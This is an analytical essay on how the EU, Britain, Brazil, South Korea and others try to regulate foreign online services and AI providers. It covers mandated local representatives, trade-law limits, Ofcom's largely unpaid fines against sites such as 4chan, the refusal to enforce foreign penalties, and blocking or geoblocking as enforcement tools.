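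Britain's *Online Safety Act* (2023) covers search services and "user-to-user" services, which let people see what other users post. A service must have "links with the United Kingdom", meaning that it has "a significant number of United Kingdom users" or that British users are one of its target markets. A service that fails both tests still has links if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents "a material risk of significant harm" to them. This is a broad version of the effects doctrine, because the regulator, Ofcom, can act before harm occurs, for example against a small foreign forum that encourages suicide. But the risk must come from users' posts or search results, and a chatbot's own answers are often neither.

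### Which chatbots these laws cover

A chatbot that answers only from its trained model does not fit the DSA well, because it isn't passing on information that someone else supplied. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* describes these as assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' well-being, elections and public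 security, among others. OpenAI must also pay for a yearly independent audit.

The designation leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT's ordinary chat function is covered. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a conversation, which need not involve a search. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of the search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, adds that the platform label would have brought protection from liability. That protection is for companies that store what their users supply, so OpenAI would have struggled to use it for answers that its own model wrote.

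British law has a similar gap. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. But if a user posts a chatbot's answer on a social network, the Act treats it like any other post.

The gap affected Grok, which xAI offers both inside the social network X and as a separate app. In February 2026 Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the separate app, while continuing its investigation of X, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. An EU official made a similar distinction, telling Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

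Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. MLex reported in *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) that the Act would bring AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content. This extension had not taken effect by early December.

### A presence created by law

OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, so it needs no representative in the EU. If P offered the same product to Europeans without an office in the EU, it would have to appoint a representative under several laws, which the table compares.

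| Rule | Who must appoint a representative | What the representative does | Can an authority fine the representative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 27 | Companies outside the EU that target or monitor people there, unless the processing is occasional and low-risk | Answers authorities and individuals, and keeps a record of the processing | Only for breaching its own duties, in the European Data Protection Board's view |
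| DSA, Article 13 | Any intermediary service offered in the EU with no establishment there, however small | Receives the authorities' decisions and cooperates in carrying them out | It can be liable for the provider's breaches |
| AI Act, Article 22 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Checks the provider's documents, keeps them for ten years and gives them to authorities on request | Yes, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
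| AI Act, Article 54 | Foreign providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk | Does the same for the AI Office | The Act sets no fine for it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Foreign providers above any of the law's three size thresholds | Submits safety results to the ministry and helps with the duties for high-impact systems | No, the law treats its breaches as the provider's |

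Appointing a representative is easy. In its DSA guidance, *Designation of legal representatives*, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán asks for a signed letter on the provider's letterhead with the company's details. One representative may act for many providers, and firms such as Prighter sell the service.

Appointing a representative benefits a provider under the DSA because the country where the representative is based normally supervises the provider. P can therefore choose its regulator by choosing where to appoint its representative. The Dubai-based messaging service Telegram appointed a firm in Brussels and so came under the Belgian regulator. If P appoints nobody, any of the 27 member states may act against it, but once one gives notice of proceedings, the others may not start their own over the same breach. The GDPR offers no such benefit, because a company with a representative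 but no establishment still faces every national authority.

The laws differ most on whether a representative is liable for the provider. In 2021 the High Court in London dismissed a claim against the British representative of World Compliance, an American company that held a profile of the claimant. The judge held that the GDPR did not make representatives liable for the companies they represented. The DSA does make them liable, but this helps only if the representative has money. If P had a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, the maximum DSA fine would be €60 million, far more than a small representative firm could pay. The firm would probably demand a guarantee from P or refuse the job. The DSA requires P to give its representative enough resources to comply with the authorities' decisions, but a provider that intends to ignore those decisions is unlikely to provide them.

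Under the AI Act, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and inform the authorities. This could give the AI Office a warning from someone who has seen the provider's documents. But the representative sees mainly what the provider sends it, and a firm that often reported its clients would soon lose most of its business.

South Korea's privacy law required large foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent before its AI Basic Act did, and politicians complained that some companies used agencies that merely passed on messages. Since October 2025, the privacy law has required a foreign company that controls a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary. This helps with a company like Google but not with P, which has no Korean subsidiary. The AI Basic Act's maximum fine, about $21,000, is too small to make a large provider appoint anyone.

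The Online Safety Act does not require providers to appoint a local representative. Ofcom can serve notices by email and has fined foreign websites that way, although collecting the fines is harder. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, individuals can also face criminal liability under the new Crime and Policing Act if a company disobeys an Ofcom decision about intimate images. This will do little to deter executives who never travel to Britain.

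### X in Brazil

The best-known dispute over a local representative began when Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block users whom he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. On 17 August 2024 X said it was closing its Brazilian office because Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilians could still use the service.

On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. X did not, and on 30 August he ordered it blocked throughout Brazil, where it had more than 20 million users. Anyone who used a VPN to get around the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and had 18.35 million reais transferred from X's and Starlink's accounts to pay X's fines.

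X gave way within three weeks. On 20 September it named Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, who had held the role before, as its representative. Moraes then demanded another 10 million reais from X, because the service had briefly become available again during the block, and 300,000 reais from Conceição. He lifted the block on 8 October, after X had paid the fines, which totalled about 28.6 million reais ($5.2 million).

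This shows that a country can force even a defiant company to appoint a representative, but the pressure came from the block and the frozen money. X had kept a bank account in Brazil and Musk had another business there, advantages Brazil would not have over P. A block alone might still work on P if P had many Brazilian subscribers. Blocking did not work as quickly on the video site Rumble, which Moraes blocked in February 2025 for having no representative in Brazil. Rumble had sued him in Florida instead of appointing one.

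The case also supports X's complaint about mandatory representatives. A representative gives a court an address to write to and a person to punish, but that person may have no power over the company's decisions. Moraes's defenders can reply that X was openly disobeying a court, and that Brazilian companies have managers whom a judge can hold responsible. But governments that want to silence critics can use a representative in the same way. A safety law could reduce this danger by letting a firm act as the representative, as the EU's rules do, and by ruling out personal penalties for decisions the representative did not make.

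In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that online services operating in the country must have a seat and a representative there.

### Do trade agreements forbid it?

Some trade agreements bar governments from requiring foreign service companies to set up locally. The best-known is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and, since December 2024, the United Kingdom. Article 10.6 bars members from requiring a service supplier from another member to maintain "a representative office or any form of enterprise", or to be resident, as a condition of supplying a service across the border. The 2012 trade agreement between the United States and South Korea contains almost the same rule, so an American AI company could object to South Korea's domestic-agent requirement on this ground. Neither the EU nor Brazil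 is in the CPTPP, though the EU's trade agreement with Britain has a similar clause.

P's government could argue that an agent with legal powers, paid for by P and required by law, is effectively a local presence. Article 10.6 is meant to spare foreign companies the cost of setting up in each market. It protects them much less if the host country may require a resident agent who holds documents and answers for P's conduct.

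The text favours the host country, however, because P does not maintain an office or an enterprise by hiring an independent firm, and P itself does not have to be resident. The drafters also knew the difference between an agent and an office, since the CPTPP's intellectual property chapter expressly lets members require foreigners to appoint a local agent in legal procedures, if this is necessary for compliance and is not a disguised restriction on trade. A complainant could reply that the services chapter has no such permission. But the permission is an exception to the duty to treat foreigners and locals alike, not to the ban on requiring offices. This suggests that the drafters saw an agent requirement as possible discrimination, which is a separate objection.

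Practice also suggests that the CPTPP allows countries to require a local representative. Britain joined while its version of the GDPR required many foreign companies to appoint a British representative, and no other member is known to have challenged this. A rule like Vietnam's would be much harder to defend. A 2022 decree let the police ministry order some foreign online companies to open a branch or representative office, which the CPTPP forbids in almost the same words.

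Even if a panel treated a mandated agent as a forbidden presence, the host country could rely on exceptions in the CPTPP that come from world trade law. These cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to secure compliance with other lawful rules, including rules on privacy and safety. An AI safety law fits easily within these subjects, but it would be harder to show that requiring an agent is necessary. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that a measure is not necessary if a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available, and the obvious alternative to a mandated agent is a contact email address.

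The DSA already requires every intermediary service to name an electronic contact point for the authorities, so the EU would have to show what a representative adds. Its best argument is that the representative can be held liable, whereas the GDPR's representative adds less because it is mostly a point of contact. The DSA's stricter duty may therefore be easier to justify as necessary, provided it improves compliance. The host country would also have to show that the duty does not discriminate unjustifiably against foreign companies, which should be easier if the cost is small and local companies already answer to the same authority.

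The objection is of limited use to P in any case. Only governments can bring a claim under Article 10.6. A government that won would gain the right to retaliate on trade, but the host country's law would stay in force.

### Who appoints a representative

Reliable figures on compliance are scarce, partly because authorities cannot easily list all the foreign companies that should have appointed a representative. In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the Commission urged authorities to act more vigorously against foreign companies that had none.

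Turkey provides the clearest example of success. From October 2020, a social network with more than a million daily users in the country had to appoint a local representative. If it refused, it faced fines of 10 million and then 30 million lira, then a ban on Turkish companies buying its advertisements, and finally the authorities could slow the service by up to 90%. YouTube agreed in December 2020, Facebook in January 2021 and Twitter that March, after the advertising ban had begun. None of them waited for the slowdown. Human-rights groups had urged the companies to refuse, because a representative would make it easier for the government to force them to remove criticism.

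Germany had less success with Telegram. German law required large social networks to name an agent in the country who could receive official letters, so that the government would not have to search for a working address. Telegram named nobody, and the authorities could not deliver their letters to the company in Dubai. In early 2022 the interior ministry reached Telegram with Google's help. That October the Federal Office of Justice fined Telegram €5.125 million, of which €875,000 was for having no agent.

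Pressure on its service changed how DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, behaved. South Korea's privacy authority began asking how the company handled Korean users' data soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a domestic agent on 10 February and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. Korean app stores then stopped offering the app until late April while the company made changes. The agent gave the authority a point of contact, but DeepSeek also had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep its Korean users.

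Companies that have nothing to lose in a country have less reason to appoint a representative there. The Dutch privacy authority fined Locatefamily.com for not appointing one. Clearview had already stopped serving European clients when Italy ordered it in 2022 to appoint a representative and delete its data on people in Italy, and it has continued to deny that the GDPR applies to it. Small providers may fail to comply unknowingly. For example, a developer in Brazil with three customers in Spain may need a DSA representative but has probably never heard of the duty.

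The duty to appoint a local representative is most useful for the many providers that intend to obey the law but would otherwise answer foreign authorities slowly or not at all. For them, a representative can save months of letters and arguments about whether a notice arrived. It also helps authorities identify which company in a group is responsible for a service.

The duty to appoint a local representative can help against defiant providers even if they never appoint one, because the breach is easy to prove. To prove that a provider's model is unsafe, an authority needs expertise and documents, which the provider may refuse to supply. It can establish without the provider's help that there is no representative. A legislature can attach serious consequences to this breach, such as Turkey's advertising ban or Brazil's block, but the penalty needs to be proportionate because failing to appoint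 a representative does not prove that a provider's chatbot is dangerous.

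## Collecting fines and blocking services when the provider stays abroad

Some providers ignore foreign regulators altogether. Britain's experience with them is well documented because Ofcom has been fining websites run from abroad since 2025 and Parliament has asked what happened to the money. Ofcom's most open opponent is 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously.

Ofcom relied on 4chan's own figures when it decided that the Online Safety Act covered the site. 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that over 7% of its users, or about 1.4 million people, were British. Only the United States had more users, according to the court opinion excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

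### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom formally demanded 4chan's risk assessment. The Online Safety Act requires sites to assess how likely their users are to encounter illegal material. In June Ofcom also asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue, which it uses to set the maximum fine (£18 million or 10% of that revenue, whichever is greater). 4chan answered neither demand. On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. The daily penalty reached its £6,000 limit that December.

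The second set of fines concerned the site itself and totalled £520,000. On 19 March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan £450,000 for failing to check users' ages before showing them pornography, £50,000 for lacking a proper risk assessment, and £20,000 for terms of service that did not explain how the site protects people from illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), a case page that the regulator kept updating, further penalties of £800 a day would run from 3 April until 1 June unless 4chan complied, which could add £48,000.

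4chan refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, the company's American lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported.

### The forums' lawsuit in Washington

4chan had already sued Ofcom in federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025, together with the company that runs Kiwi Farms, another American forum. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* lists their arguments. They objected that Ofcom had emailed its demands instead of using the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with legal papers. They also argued that the Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and conflicted with Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

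Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 without deciding any of those points. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 bars suits against foreign governments and their agencies in American courts unless an exception applies. The forums invoked the commercial activity exception, but Contreras held that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, something private businesses don't do. He added that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", and that Congress could change the immunity law.

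*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Contreras's discussion of what would happen if Ofcom came to the United States to collect. The forums had told him that they had no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably need an American court. Contreras wrote that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and cited a 1995 refusal to enforce a British libel judgment. He added that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments, even those that don't conflict with the Constitution.

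These remarks were *obiter dicta*, not a holding, so they do not bind other judges. Nobody had asked Contreras to enforce a fine, and by Byrne's account neither side had argued about penalties. Contreras also took no position on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, notes that the constitutional questions could return if Ofcom tries to collect in the United States. Byrne thinks the case is over in practice. He is an advocate for one side, but the older law supports him on the unpaid fines.

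### Why courts refuse foreign penalties

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". A fine is a use of state power, and a judge who collected one for a foreign government would be using local officers to enforce that government's power. The judge might also have to decide whether the foreign law was acceptable. Judge Learned Hand warned in 1929 that a court that ruled on another state's public order laws could commit its own state to a position that seriously embarrassed the other.

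The leading American test comes from *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York law made company officers who signed a false statement personally liable for the company's debts, and a creditor who had won a judgment under it tried to collect in Maryland. The Supreme Court asked whether the law's purpose was to punish a wrong against the public or to compensate an injured person. It decided that this law compensated the creditor, so Maryland had to enforce the judgment.

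Suppose a regulator in country B fines P $1 million because its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and a court in B orders P to pay $1 million to a woman who followed the advice. If P's money is in the United States, an American judge would almost certainly refuse to collect the fine. The judge could enforce the award to the woman if B's court had a fair basis for hearing the case and the result did not offend American public policy. Ofcom could ask a British court to turn its fine into a judgment, but an American judge would probably still refuse to collect it because the money would go to the state as a punishment.

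Courts in other countries, including England, also refuse to collect foreign penalties, so California would have difficulty collecting a $1 million fine from a London laboratory under SB 53, the state's AI safety law. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments does not help, because it excludes administrative matters. Even within the United States, the Supreme Court has said that states have no duty to honour each other's penal judgments.

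Congress passed a separate protection for speech, the SPEECH Act, in 2010 after a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in London against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold only 23 copies in England. The Act bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction by American standards. An American who loses such a case abroad can ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable.

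The SPEECH Act covers only defamation and similar claims, so it doesn't apply to Ofcom's fines. It could protect the provider if someone in Norway won damages because its chatbot had falsely called him a murderer.

### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Two bills in Congress would let Americans, including companies, sue foreign agencies that try to censor them, according to Byrne, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. The GRANITE Act, which has House and Senate versions, and the HOMEFRONT Act, a House bill, would each remove the agencies' immunity and allow the suits in federal court.

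A company that won such a suit would have the same trouble collecting abroad that Ofcom has. Ofcom keeps its money in Britain, and a British judge is unlikely to make it pay an American company for enforcing British law. The bills might also put the United States in breach of international law. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Other countries could pass similar laws, and British firms that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 might then sue the US Commerce Department in London.

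The threat of a suit could still make a small regulator hesitate. How much it would protect an AI provider depends on what counts as censorship. An order to stop a chatbot from describing methods of suicide restricts what it can tell users, unlike an order to report a stolen model. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### What Ofcom has collected

Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, according to a letter that Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, sent to a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026. Two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, explained that Ofcom has to find people and assets abroad and then persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Some companies make this harder by incorporating in places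 that publish little about who owns them.

Two weeks later Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a House of Commons committee that nine remained unpaid. The political blog Guido Fawkes, quoted by Tsai, reported that four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. The blog described eleven fines, but Griffiths's letter shows that eleven is the number of providers. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money".

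Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the aim was to change behaviour, not to count fines (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). There is some evidence that enforcement does this. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS, a pornography company with at least 18 websites, £1 million for having no age checks. Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025) reported that AVS then introduced them on every site under investigation, but MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026) found that it had missed the deadline to pay. In March 2026 Ofcom reported that nearly 80 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages.

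Byrne's own figures support this. He writes that Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. The others may not all have obeyed in full, but most evidently preferred to deal with Ofcom. Supporters of the Act nevertheless call its enforcement a paper tiger, according to *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026).

Ofcom began with small, dangerous sites, most of them based abroad, so its record is weak evidence about large companies. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily, and Ofcom can send bailiffs to their British offices if they don't.

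### Clearview's unpaid fines

European privacy authorities have had no more success with Clearview AI, an American face-search company whose EU penalties total about €96 million. When the Dutch authority imposed the largest fine in September 2024, it said that Clearview had not changed its conduct after the earlier fines and that the authority was investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable.

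In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview AI, and it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make travelling to Europe risky for the managers, though it would not bring them to Austria.

The British fine is still under appeal, so the Information Commissioner cannot yet try to collect it. Even if the regulator wins every remaining argument about the law's scope and the company's conduct, it will face the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties.

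### Orders to companies in the regulator's own country

Country B can give orders to companies on its own territory without help from P or P's home government. Even Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, accepts this. He writes that if Britain blocks 4chan, it will be censoring its own people, not his client, and that "the UK has the sovereign right to do that."

Blocking orders usually require internet access providers to block the service. The easiest method is to stop looking up the service's name in the directory that turns website names into network addresses. Users can get round this by choosing another directory or a VPN. Blocking the address itself is harder to get round but may also block unrelated services that share it. In October 2024 an Italian system meant to block pirated football broadcasts cut off part of Google Drive.

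Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. People were using it on X to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices that month and thought the company's reply relied too much on users reporting abuse. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

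Neither government had to collect a fine or win a case in America. But Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations in the same week, and the scandal was damaging X everywhere, so it is unclear how much the two blocks contributed.

Governments can also put pressure on app stores, because Apple and Google have offices and money in most countries. In Italy, DeepSeek's app disappeared from both stores on 29 January 2025, a day after the privacy authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, but Italians could still use the website. A year later DeepSeek negotiated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings,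 in Italian, that its chatbot can make things up.

In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to consider such reports but leaves the decision to them.

Cutting off payments can be more effective than blocking if a service depends on subscriptions. In 2006 the US Congress barred banks and card companies from handling payments for illegal online gambling. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar, lost more than half of its market value in a day and stopped taking American bets after the president signed the law. A court may also be able to seize money that local customers owe the provider. If a firm in B owes P $200,000 for last month's use of P's model, B's court could order the firm to pay the regulator instead. P can avoid this by asking for payment in advance.

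Regulators can act against the provider's customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch authority later warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect heavy fines. Regulators can enforce such fines because the customers are based in their own countries.

Enforcing personal liability depends on the person travelling to the country, as Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus* did. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024, partly over the company's refusal to answer official requests. The next month Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the telephone numbers and network addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Britain's power to prosecute is narrower. SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide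 forum in breach of Online Safety Act* notes that the Act makes only some failures criminal and rules out prosecution if Ofcom has already imposed a fine. Governments can also use the threat of arrest to silence critics, an objection people raised to Brazil's treatment of X's representative.

### Paying customers, free users and downloadable models

A message board can survive most blocking measures. When Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, dropped Kiwi Farms in 2022, the forum found other suppliers and came back. An AI provider that runs its own model would probably find this harder, because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which few hosting companies can supply. Its main customers are also often businesses with offices, auditors and lawyers, which may be less willing to keep using a blocked service.

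Suppose provider P earns $40 million a year in country B, $30 million from firms and $10 million from individuals. If B blocks P's website and one in five individuals gets around the block, P loses $8 million a year. It may lose nothing from the firms, whose software can reach P through servers abroad. If B instead forbids its firms to buy from P, P can lose most of the $30 million, because firms cannot easily hide regular payments from their auditors. The table compares the measures for different kinds of service.

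| Measure in B | Paid service that P runs | Free chatbot that P runs | Model that anyone can download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network block | Stops most individuals, but few firms | Stops users without a VPN | Stops some downloads, but not copies already made |
| App-store removal | Stops new phone users | Stops new phone users, but the website still works | Little effect |
| Payment cut-off | Stops most subscriptions | No effect, unless P sells advertising | No effect |
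| Orders to local firms | Strong | Weak, because few users are firms | Works on firms that use the model openly |
| Liability of executives | Only if they travel | Only if they travel | Only if they travel |

Many firms buy AI models through the large cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so B could also order the local branch of a cloud company to stop selling P's model to customers in B. An order to stop hosting P altogether would cut off P's users in other countries as well, and the cloud company would have good reason to contest it.

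These measures work less well once the model is public. On 29 January 2025, the day before Italy's order against DeepSeek, Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, where customers could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek. Anyone with suitable equipment could also download R1 and run it at home. The Garante's order concerned DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data, and for that purpose it did not matter who else ran the model. An order meant to keep a dangerous model out of Italy would have failed. B can still regulate a local company that hosts such a model or sells a product built on it, but it has little hold over a person who runs a copy privately.

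Blocking also hurts the country that does it. Italian users lost ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 while OpenAI dealt with the Garante's demands. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that, compared with software developers in other European countries, Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for ways round the block rose. A provider has less reason to fear being blocked by a country whose firms depend on it. A regulator can make the threat more believable by limiting it to one function, such as image editing, or to new customers.

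### Whether geoblocking counts as compliance

Many sites that Ofcom investigated responded by blocking British visitors. Four file-sharing services did so in 2025, and Ofcom closed their cases, according to MLex's *Ofcom fines 4chan under Online Safety Act* (2025). Ofcom accepts an effective geoblock in place of safety measures. This fits the limits of its power, because the Act protects people in Britain and leaves a provider free to serve everyone else as it likes. Goldsmith described the same choice for CompuServe, which could follow German law or leave Germany.

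The hardest case is an American-based suicide forum that campaigners link to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Its first geoblocks worked badly, and registered British users could log in without a VPN. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to block the site. The provider then closed that gap. In July Ofcom (2026) said it had no further legal route, because a court can order a block only while a provider is still breaking its duties. An unpaid fine is not enough to justify a block, and the Act does not allow an order that would take effect if the geoblock were removed.

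Bereaved families have good reason to be dissatisfied. Determined users can still reach the forum through a VPN, and the provider can remove the geoblock whenever Ofcom stops watching. The provider has also paid nothing for the period when the site was open to British users. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek a block solely because a fine is unpaid, and obtain orders in advance against sites that could easily return. Byrne expects such powers to amount to censorship without a proper hearing, and thinks that VPNs would defeat them. His first objection is a good reason to keep the decision with a judge. His second applies equally to the provider's own geoblock, and both measures still stop most people.

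A geoblock is evasion if the provider keeps charging customers it knows are in Britain, but a few users with VPNs should not count against the provider. A company that leaves a country still owes any fine for its past conduct there, but leaving Britain also removes Ofcom's main means of pressure.

Geoblocking protects only people who would otherwise have used the service. That is enough for age checks, but not for the other harms AI laws address. A criminal in country A used P's model to help attack the hospital in country C, so blocking users in C would not have protected it. C would need P to refuse requests for help with such attacks from everyone, but P has no customers, app or income in C that C could cut off.
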